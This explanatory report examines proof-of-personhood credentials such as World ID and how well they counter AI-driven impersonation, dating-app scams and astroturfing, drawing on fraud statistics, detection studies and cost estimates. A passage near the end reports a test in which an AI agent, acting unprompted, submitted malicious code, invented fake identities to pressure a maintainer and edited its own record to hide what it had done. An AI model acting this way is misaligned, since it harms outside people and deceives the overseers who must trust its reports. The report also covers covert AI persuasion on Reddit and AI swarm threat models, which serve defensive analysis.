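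The design of the credential affects how easily a website could do this. If one issuer serves the whole world and the proof shows only that the holder is on its list, the website cannot tell whether a credential comes from Nairobi or New York. Regional issuers and passport proofs that reveal the country make the difference visible. Buterin's mixture of issuers would protect pseudonyms better but could expose people to this kind of discrimination. Issuers could reduce the risk by joining a shared list that hides which of them checked each person.

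Leibo and colleagues also worry that, even if nobody sells a credential, passing a scan could become so important that it displaces other ways of recognizing a person, such as knowing someone as a good friend, an artist or a community leader. They contrast a biometric check, a "thin technical act", with the much richer practice of treating someone with dignity. People might also get so many requests to authorize their AI agents that they either spend hours answering them or approve everything without looking.

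A check at sign-up need not have this effect. The danger is greatest when an institution trusts the scan over what people already know. Suppose a village nurse everyone has known for 30 years cannot join the clinic's new online system because an injury has made her irises unreadable. Her colleagues have far better evidence that she is a person than an Orb could provide, and a humane system would let them vouch for her.

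### Compared with what?

Defenders of personhood credentials reply that the alternative may be worse. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception might turn to identification systems that link people's legal names to a complete record of their online activity. They cite a proposal by China's government to connect online activity with legal identities. Buterin says that today, outside a few experimental systems, proving almost anything from an ID means handing over the whole ID, and the phone numbers that many sites use instead often leak.

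This reply is strong where a website already demands a passport scan, because replacing the scan with a credential would let the site keep out duplicate accounts while learning much less about its users. But it is weak for sites that now ask for nothing. A gardening forum that would never demand passports might readily require an anonymous credential, because doing so seems harmless and takes users one tap. Its members could then no longer start over under a new name, and they would see only a little less spam.

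How much privacy people lose depends partly on law. Adler and colleagues recommend that policymakers decide which services should accept a personhood credential in place of full identification. Requiring those services to accept one would reduce what people have to reveal. Policymakers would also need a rule against checks by sites that have no good reason to make them. The Spanish agency similarly expects a company to consider less intrusive methods before it scans anyone's eyes.

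## Does proof of personhood stop impersonation?

Proof of personhood does little to stop impersonation, because an impersonator is usually a real person and needs only one account. Someone who gets a call from a person claiming to be a relative or a manager wants to know whether the claim is true, which an anonymous credential cannot show. Tools that can help verify this include call-backs, code words and cryptographic keys exchanged in advance. Proof of personhood is more useful against scammers who depend on large numbers of fake profiles.

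### Three kinds of victim

In mid-June 2025 somebody used an AI-generated voice to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, according to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the account's display name was an email address that did not work, and that US authorities suspected the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. Fortune (2025) reported no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone.

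Companies have lost money to fake video calls. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call on which every other participant was a deepfake. The employee had doubted the first message but believed the people on the call. Torpey notes that World now uses the case to advertise its identity check for Zoom. The Next Web (2026) mentions a similar attack on a multinational firm in Singapore in 2025. Police there said that the firm's finance director sent about $499,000 after a Zoom call with fake executives, and grew suspicious only when they asked for another $1.4 million.

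Scammers also target families. In July 2025, a woman in Florida paid $15,000 after a caller who sounded like her crying daughter claimed to have caused a car accident. Relatives then reached the real daughter, who was at work. The family believed AI had cloned her voice, although a frightened parent might also mistake a human impersonator for her child.

### How much of the loss involves AI?

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4 percent of all losses reported to the FBI that year, and an average of roughly $40,000 per complaint. Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, an American organization for older people.

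Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which do not always involve posing as a particular person. These scams accounted for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, leaving about $261 million for everything else. Three types of fraud that rely heavily on false identities cost far more in total. A brochure by IC3, the FBI's complaint center, lists $3 billion for business email compromise (in which criminals often pose as a boss or supplier), $929 million for romance and confidence scams, and $797.9 million for government impersonation. Even if the remaining $261 million all came from these three types, AI would account for less than 6 percent of their losses.

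The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. They depend on people mentioning AI in their complaints, and someone fooled by a good clone may never learn that it was one. But in those figures, impersonators still steal most of their money without any known use of AI, so a tool that only detects generated voices and faces would leave most of the problem in place.

Some larger estimates are misleading. When Zoom (2026) announced its partnership with World, it cited a Deloitte estimate that AI-enabled fraud in the United States could grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The FBI recorded about $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime of every kind in 2023, so the $12.3 billion probably covers fraud in general.

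### Can people hear or see the difference?

People recognize cloned voices and generated faces only slightly better than chance, and sometimes worse. In 2025 Sarah Barrington and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, played people short recordings of real speakers and AI clones. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 percent of the time. They identified the clones as AI-generated about 60 percent of the time. In another 2025 study, by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, participants judged 58 percent of cloned voices and 62 percent of real ones to be human.

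The 80 percent figure is more relevant to a family-emergency call, because a mother who answers the phone must judge whether the caller is her daughter, not whether it is software. She knows her daughter's voice much better than the participants knew the voices they heard, which should help her. But she is frightened, she hears the voice over a phone line, and nobody has warned her to expect a fake. Sobbing does not help her decide, because software can imitate displays of emotion.

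Faces are at least as difficult. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that 315 people sorting real from generated faces were right 48 percent of the time. Another group, given training and feedback, reached 59 percent. In a 2025 study by Katie Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants spotted only 31 percent of generated faces, and "super-recognizers", exceptionally good at remembering faces, spotted 41 percent. Five minutes of training on common flaws in generated faces raised those figures to 51 and 64 percent.

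These experiments used still pictures, but people did little better with video. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on deepfakes and found that people were right an average of 57 percent of the time for video and about 56 percent overall, which was not significantly better than guessing. Image and video generators have improved since then, so training people to look for flaws is likely to help less each year.

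### Some person, but which one?

Suppose Signal had required a World ID in June 2025. Rubio's impersonator could have looked into an Orb, received a genuine credential and opened one account. Signal would have found that his nullifier was new and marked him as a verified human. He could then have set his display name to Rubio's and sent the same voicemails. Every check would have worked, and the verification mark might have made the messages more convincing.

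The foreign ministers could not have detected the impersonation by comparing credentials. Even if the real Rubio had a World ID and used it elsewhere, his nullifier would be different at every service. This keeps Lena's employer from linking her political posts to her, but it also prevents people from checking whether an account on one service belongs to someone they know from another.

An issuer that has checked a passport could let the holder reveal their name. This would make sense for a diplomat, who has no reason to stay anonymous when writing to a foreign minister. But two people can share a name, and a name alone would not show that the sender held the office. The minister would need a statement from the State Department that the account belonged to the secretary of state.

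But an anonymous credential can help protect an account that people already trust. Suppose Lena's gardening forum has tied her account to the nullifier a41c. A thief who steals her password cannot produce a valid proof for that code without the secret on her phone, so the forum can refuse him without learning Lena's name. Axios reports that DocuSign is testing World ID to confirm that a real human, not a bot or a compromised account, is behind a digital signature. To rule out a human thief, DocuSign would have to link the account to its owner's credential before the theft.

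### Keys, call-backs and code words

Every tool for recognizing a particular person depends on something the two sides arranged earlier. In Signal, each phone holds a secret key, and the app computes a 60-digit "safety number" from the two people's public keys. If the two people compare this number in person, they know that later messages come from the same phones. Someone can copy a name, a photograph and a voice, but an impostor's new account will have a different key.

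This fails when the two people have never compared numbers, and most of the officials who heard from the fake Rubio may never have done so with the real one. Keys also change, usually harmlessly, when someone reinstalls the app or gets a new phone, so people learn to ignore the warning that a key has changed. And a thief with someone's unlocked phone has the right key and the whole message history.

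A digital signature ties a key to the exact words of a message. If a finance chief signs an instruction to pay $499,000 to an account, changing one digit of the account number makes the signature invalid. The instruction also needs a date and a reference number so that a criminal cannot submit it twice. A signature does not show that the finance chief understood the instruction, and malware on her computer might display one instruction and sign another. For large payments, a company can require signatures from two people on separate devices, so that stealing one device or deceiving one person isn't enough to authorize a payment.

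Calling back requires no new technology. The person who gets the request hangs up and dials a number they already had, never one from the message. This defeats a cloned voice and a faked caller ID because the new call goes to the real person, as it did when the Florida woman's relatives reached her daughter. Criminals can get around it by stealing the impersonated person's phone or persuading a phone company to move that person's number to their own SIM card. Perhaps more often, the real person is unreachable, which a scammer can explain in advance by saying that her phone is broken and she is using a police officer's.

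A code word works in that situation because the real daughter can say it on any phone. It serves the same purpose as asking about a memory that only two people share, but the family plans it in advance. If they pick a word at random from a list of 2,000, a caller with one guess has a one in 2,000 chance of getting it right, whereas the name of a dog may be on the daughter's social media. The family should agree on the word face to face and keep it out of their messages, where a hacker could find it.

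A scammer can get a family's code word by calling the daughter first, pretending to be her mother and asking for it. The family therefore needs a rule about who asks and who answers, and should replace the word after each use. People also forget words in a panic. If the parents hang up on everyone who gets the word wrong, they may abandon a daughter who really has had an accident. They need a call-back or a question about a shared memory as a second check.

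An impostor can also refuse any of these checks, perhaps claiming that the battery is dying, the deal is secret or there is no time. A company can prepare for this with a rule that nobody sends money until the check succeeds, whoever is asking. The rule also protects junior employees, who might otherwise have to accuse the chief executive of being an impostor.

### What the Zoom badge proves

World's check for Zoom became generally available to business customers in October 2026. According to Torpey, it compares three pictures of a participant's face: the image the Orb took at enrollment, a live selfie in World's app, and frames from the Zoom video. The Orb signs its image, and the user's phone stores it. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a badge on the participant's video, even people who don't use World. The comparison runs on the participant's device, and World says no personal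 data leaves the phone, according to The Next Web.

Comparing the selfie with the enrollment image should stop someone who has borrowed or stolen an enrolled phone. Comparing the selfie with the meeting video should stop someone who takes the selfie with their own face but appears in the meeting with a generated one. Together, these checks are much better suited to stopping impersonation than an ordinary World ID.

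They still do not establish a name. Nusca writes that the badge signals that people are who they claim to be, but Zoom makes the narrower claim that a participant is human and "matches their enrollment". Enrollment at an Orb does not require a name, so a stranger could enroll, join a call claiming to be the new finance chief and earn the badge with his own face. Colleagues who knew the finance chief would see that he was somebody else, so for them the badge and a familiar face together are good evidence of identity. A new employee or outside supplier who had never seen the finance chief would learn only that the man on the screen was a real person.

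One check also keeps the badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. An attacker could verify himself with his real face at nine o'clock, then join another meeting at ten with generated video of the finance chief. Unless something triggers a new comparison, the badge could appear on the fake. Zoom lets organizations require a check in the waiting room or request one from any participant during a call, so a company could require a new check just before it approves a payment.

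A more capable attacker could steal the finance chief's phone, unlock it and feed generated video to the selfie camera and Zoom. All three pictures would then show the right face. World's app, like other selfie checks, would struggle to detect this on a phone the attacker controls. Biometric Update reports that the new World ID lets organizations replace compromised keys, but only after someone reports the theft.

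An impostor can avoid the check most easily by hosting the meeting, because the host decides whether to require it. The employee must then notice that the badge is missing and be willing to leave. It is hard to insist that employees leave while most people have no World ID, because honest clients will also lack the badge. World presented the tool as part of a set for banks and other financial firms, but named no bank as a customer at the launch.

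### Fake profiles on dating apps

Anonymous proof is better suited to dating apps, because many of their scammers depend on running many accounts. Between January and September 2025, genuine users of Tinder and Hinge matched with almost 1.5 million accounts run by scammers or other bad actors, according to a congressional investigation described in *Congressional probe faults Match Group* (Greig, 2026). Match Group, which owns both apps, says the report mischaracterizes its investment in security. World commissioned and publicized a Harris Poll in which nearly three-quarters of US online daters said they had suspected a match was not a real person. As *Survey finds most online daters have suspected a match was not real* (2026) points out, the poll does not measure how many profiles are fake.

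Criminal organizations run many romance scams with trafficked workers, so a test for humans would not stop them, though a limit of one account per person might. Suppose a gang has 200 workers who each run 50 profiles. The limit would cut its 10,000 profiles to 200, and each ban would stop a worker from running scams until the gang found another credential. Buying 10,000 credentials would cost $300,000 at the $30 that buyers reportedly paid for a World ID in 2023, but $5,000 at the 50 cents that sellers advertised in 2026. A gang could recover $5,000 from a single victim.

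The best available result comes from Face Check, a video selfie that Tinder began requiring of new users in October 2025. Match Group told the investigators that pilots had reduced users' interactions with scam accounts by 70 percent in the United States. The company measured this itself, and victims' losses may not have fallen as much. Still, the result suggests that making accounts harder to open can help a great deal even when the scammers are human.

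Face Check is separate from World ID, and nobody has published a measurement of World ID's effect on scams at Tinder. Tinder tried World ID in Japan and announced in April 2026 that it would extend the option to the United States. According to ChannelLife, verified users get a badge and five free "Boosts", which show their profile to more people. These rewards encourage honest people to enroll, but a scammer with a rented credential would get them too.

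Even a strict limit of one profile per person would let a scammer use a stranger's photographs. Face Check addresses this by comparing the user's selfie with the profile pictures, which links the account to a face without requiring a legal name. A scammer who passes has to show his own face, but he can still lie about his job, his marriage and why he needs money.

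## Does proof of personhood stop astroturfing?

Proof of personhood would make astroturfing more expensive but would not stop it. It helps more against astroturfing than against impersonation, because whoever runs a fake crowd would need a real person for each account. A student with a script usually couldn't find enough people, but a wealthy lobby could pay them, and the added cost would be small for a campaign that needs only three or four voices.

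### Fake comments to public officials

One of the largest sets of fake comments on record predates today's AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found that 18 million of the more than 22 million comments it received were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers, had spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each, WNKY's *NY AG* reports. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

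The contractors that were supposed to recruit supporters for the coalition instead copied names and addresses they already had, and one used data that thieves had stolen and posted online, Fortune (2021) reports. Three agreed to pay $4.4 million. The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers knew directly of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

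A personhood credential would have worked well against both operations. A contractor who copied a woman's name still wouldn't have had the secret on her phone, and all 7.7 million of the student's comments would have carried the same nullifier.

But officials should not be counting comments. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, point out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and that the substance of each distinct argument is what matters. They add that high counts still attract press coverage and serve as a rough gauge of support, so campaigners have a reason to inflate them.

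In June 2025 a Southern California air-quality board voted 7–5 against proposed rules on cleaner heating, after receiving more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing them. Canary Media reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired the software firm CiviClick to deliver the comments. The agency asked a small number of the supposed senders whether the comments were theirs. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments, according to Government Technology. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorized comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The agency drew no firm conclusion, and one of the campaign's organizers said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region.

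A clearer case comes from Britain, where researchers found that bots had generated 76 percent of the responses to a government consultation on creating a "smokefree generation", according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). The researchers call it the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation, Sarwar reports in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (2026). However, a bot doesn't need AI to fill in a form. Officials in parts of the United States also face many seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

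### What AI changes

Older networks of fake accounts could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. With AI, one party can give every account its own voice and memory. One account might pose as a retired nurse who writes about her garden for six months before she mentions a hospital merger. Another might pose as a student who disagrees with her about everything except the merger.

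*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "malicious AI swarm" for a network of AI agents that keep persistent identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. The researchers worry most about false consensus. When ten strangers separately reach the same opinion, their agreement is some evidence that it is right, but ten accounts controlled by one party provide no more evidence than a single opinion.

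Much of this is still a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concluded in October that the components exist, but that nobody has proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Simpler versions are already active. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that researchers have found 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations.

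A large astroturfing campaign doesn't necessarily persuade anyone. Russia's Internet Research Agency used human workers to run fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and a later study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure.

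AI accounts have done better at changing individual minds. University of Zurich researchers secretly tested them on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the system. In one version, an AI model first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The system then wrote 16 replies, picked the best through a knockout tournament judged by another model, and waited about 15 minutes before posting it. A researcher reviewed every comment.

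Those personalized replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for replies written without personal details, 9 percent for replies in the forum's own style, and 3 percent for ordinary users' replies. These rates cover only 478 of the original 1,061 posts, because users later deleted the rest. The Decoder counts 137 deltas for all 1,783 AI comments, or about 8 percent. The human figure includes hurried replies, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16.

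No user publicly suggested that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet, but people who only read AI's writing are worse at spotting it than people who can ask the AI questions. The experiment tested single accounts, so it does not show how much more persuasive a group of accounts that seemed to agree would have been.

### What would 10,000 accounts cost?

To open an account on most large platforms, a person needs a phone number that can receive a code. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes in bulk, and the Cambridge researchers tracked their prices for the year to July 2025. Proof-of-personhood credentials would be much more expensive to rent. Idena's history suggests $2 to $14 a round. The lower figure is about an hour's median pay in Russia at the time, and the higher is what an account earned in each ceremony. A round lasts until the service requires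 a new proof that the original person must help provide.

| 10,000 accounts | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, unverified | $0.08 once | $800 |
| X or Instagram, unverified | $0.10 once | $1,000 |
| WhatsApp, unverified | $1.02 once | $10,200 |
| Rented credentials, low price | $2 a round | $20,000 a round |
| Rented credentials, high price | $14 a round | $140,000 a round |

A crowd on X would therefore cost 20 to 140 times as much in the first round, and the operator would have to pay again every round. With monthly rounds, a year would cost between $240,000 and $1.68 million. Unverified accounts are a little more expensive than the table shows, because some codes fail. When University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21 percent of the time and another's worked more than 90 percent.

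Running the AI also costs money. The survey-taking agent described earlier cost about 5 cents per survey. If a day of posting costs the same per account, 10,000 accounts cost $500 a day to run, and after two days the operator has spent as much on AI as on buying the accounts. Requiring a credential for each account would make the accounts the larger expense.

These figures depend heavily on repeated checks. If the World accounts advertised for 50 cents each in April 2026 were genuine, and a platform never checked them again, an astroturfer could buy 10,000 for a single payment of $5,000. A strict iris scan with no further checks might deter astroturfing less than an easier enrollment that people have to renew.

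Higher prices affect some attackers much more than others. The student who sent 7.7 million comments could not have paid for a crowd of that size. Broadband for America's $4.2 million would have rented between 300,000 and 2.1 million credentials for one round. That is far fewer than 8.5 million, but still an enormous response, since Marcum and Paine found that comments on a proposed federal rule rarely reach six figures. The lobby would have had more trouble keeping this campaign secret than one run with software, because any of the 300,000 or more people involved could have told a reporter who hired them.

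### When three accounts are enough

Some fake crowds are so small that their price hardly matters. XZ Utils, a compression program used in most versions of Linux, had a single unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2021 someone calling himself Jia Tan began contributing useful code. The next year, complaints from several other accounts appeared on the project's mailing list, saying that Collin was too slow and pressing him to let someone else help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, added a hidden way to break into computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

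Nobody has proved who ran the complaining accounts, but investigators widely believe they were sockpuppets working with Jia Tan. Even at $14 each, three rented credentials would have cost $42. An attacker who could spend more than two years gaining a maintainer's trust could easily have found three real people.

In July 2026 an AI model tried a similar trick without anyone telling it to. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents had access to the open internet and the developers' safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, researched the people who maintained it, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone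 publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) attributed the incident partly to an alignment failure, meaning the model did not reliably act as intended or stay within the limits it had been given. Jeff Foley of the security firm Veracode told Cyber Daily that the model's actions closely resembled campaigns developers already face, but were faster and more persistent.

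A credential would have been a better defense against Mythos 5 than against Jia Tan. A model can't go to an Orb or a passport office, so it would have needed to find people to lend or rent it credentials before it could open the extra accounts. However, one agent in the test left instructions that let later agents reuse its accounts, so a single verified account could still have served many agents.

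In both cases, the attacker benefited because a maintainer was willing to give in to what looked like demand from users. A project can remove much of that advantage by requiring two trusted people to read every change, no matter how many users ask for it. A maintainer could use proof of personhood to find out how many people were complaining, but not to check whether the code was safe.

### Real people with somebody else's opinion

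A limit of one account per person restricts how many accounts someone can post from, but a verified user can still have AI write every post. Reddit allows this unless a forum's moderators forbid it, according to Slashdot. Such a user is still limited to one account, while someone who pays 1,000 people to post for them effectively controls 1,000.

A puppeteer can also buy accounts, including TikTok accounts that a wholesaler advertises as having already passed China's real-name check, according to DomainTools.

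It is also hard to say when a campaign with real people becomes fake. Suppose a gas company emails half a million households, and 20,000 of them click a button that sends a letter to the air-quality board. If the letter says what they think, they have taken part in ordinary politics. But if the company hides that it paid for the campaign, officials may mistake an organized response for a spontaneous one. Every sender would pass a personhood check, so a rule requiring campaigns to disclose who paid for them would help more.

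Some astroturfing doesn't need human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles appear to be meant mainly for the software that collects text for training AI. A credential for social media accounts would not affect the network, because anyone can publish a website without one.

### Labels, rankings and bans

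A platform that accepts credentials can label verified accounts, rank them higher, or bar everyone else. Suppose 2,000 people discuss a proposed bus lane on a social network, and 400 of them are verified. A parking company that opposes the lane runs 10,000 unverified accounts and rents 100 verified ones. In the table, we assume that every account posts equally often.

| Policy | Fake share of the posts people see first | Effect on the 1,600 unverified people |
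|---|---|---|
| Label verified accounts | 83% | None |
| Rank verified accounts first | 20% | Fewer people see their posts |
| Bar unverified accounts | 20% | They cannot post |

Labels do the least because they rely on readers to notice them. In the experiment on AI-written advice described earlier, nearly a third of participants misremembered what the researchers had told them. A badge next to a name also doesn't help someone who sees only that a post has 4,000 likes. The platform would need to show how many of those likes came from verified people.

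Ranking unverified accounts lower hides most of the fake crowd while letting everyone speak, so it suits most discussions better than a ban. It still disadvantages people who cannot enroll or need to stay hidden. Barring unverified accounts makes more sense for a poll or a petition, where the result is a count.

Rented accounts have more influence under either policy when fewer real people are verified. The company's 100 verified accounts make up 20 percent of the verified group when 400 real people have joined it, but only about 6 percent when 1,600 have. The first platforms to favor verified accounts would therefore be the easiest to manipulate with rented ones.

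### What Reddit did in 2026

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules on March 25, 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted bots began carrying an "[App]" label on their profiles on March 31, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also began asking some accounts to verify that a human was behind them. Huffman said Reddit would do this only in "rare" cases where an account seemed "fishy", and that it might restrict accounts that failed, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

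Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID and was considering World ID. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer uses after its owner unlocks the device. Using one shows that somebody probably touched the device, but the same person can make a passkey for each of 50 accounts. Reddit's first methods therefore test for presence, not uniqueness, and do little against one person who runs many accounts by hand.

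By July, Reddit's software was stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20 percent in a year, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). These figures come from Reddit and can't show that human verification worked, because most of that year came before Reddit announced it in March, and Reddit had also introduced AI models to detect coordinated fake behavior. Reddit was already removing about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026).

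Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) explains that marketers have a growing reason to plant posts on Reddit, because AI chatbots cite it more than almost any other source. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes for sale at 2 cents each and estimates that 20 of them, or 40 cents' worth, can lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. If Reddit counted only votes from people with credentials, those 20 votes would cost $40 to $280 at the rental prices above, which a mattress company might well pay.

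X's October 2026 test for flagged accounts is similar to Reddit's approach. X also shows which country an account comes from, but many of the vendors in the Cambridge study sell ways around such labels.

Platforms have mixed motives for going further. Novaknown reports that advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts can inflate the activity figures on which such revenue depends. But Reddit also sells its posts to AI companies as human conversation, and those companies would presumably pay less if they stopped believing that humans wrote the posts. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to reduce manipulation only enough to keep users from leaving. They suggest requiring audited figures on bot traffic so that advertisers can see what they are paying for.

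### Disclosure laws and the search for coordination

Lawmakers can also require bots to identify themselves. A California law in force since 2019 forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Neither law requires ordinary users to prove they are human, so they avoid the loss of privacy that credentials can bring.

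Such laws work on companies that want to comply and have little effect on anyone else. California's law covers only accounts whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so an operator who approves each post, as the Zurich researchers did, might escape it. A campaign that concerns neither a sale nor an election might also escape it. Penalties also usually come late. New York announced its settlement with the three contractors in 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted to repeal net neutrality.

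Platforms can instead look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Suppose two accounts each share 20 links in a month, from 10,000 equally popular ones. By chance they would have an average of 0.04 links in common, so if they have ten in common, one party probably controls both. In practice, software has to allow for some links being much more popular than others, since millions of people share the same big story.

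AI makes this kind of detection harder because accounts can vary their wording, timing and interests. The accounts eventually have to push the same cause, which leaves a trace, but an operator can hide it among hundreds of unrelated posts. Detection also flags innocent people. Members of a tenants' union who all post about a rent increase on the evening of a meeting may look like a botnet. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate this sort of genuine campaign.

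Credentials would make detection more effective, though they can't replace it. If X finds and bans 1,000 fake accounts today, their operator can replace them for about $100. If each account required a credential and the ban applied to its holder, the operator would have to find 1,000 new people. But anyone banned by mistake would also suffer more, because they couldn't open another account. A platform that combines the two methods therefore needs stronger evidence before it bans anyone.
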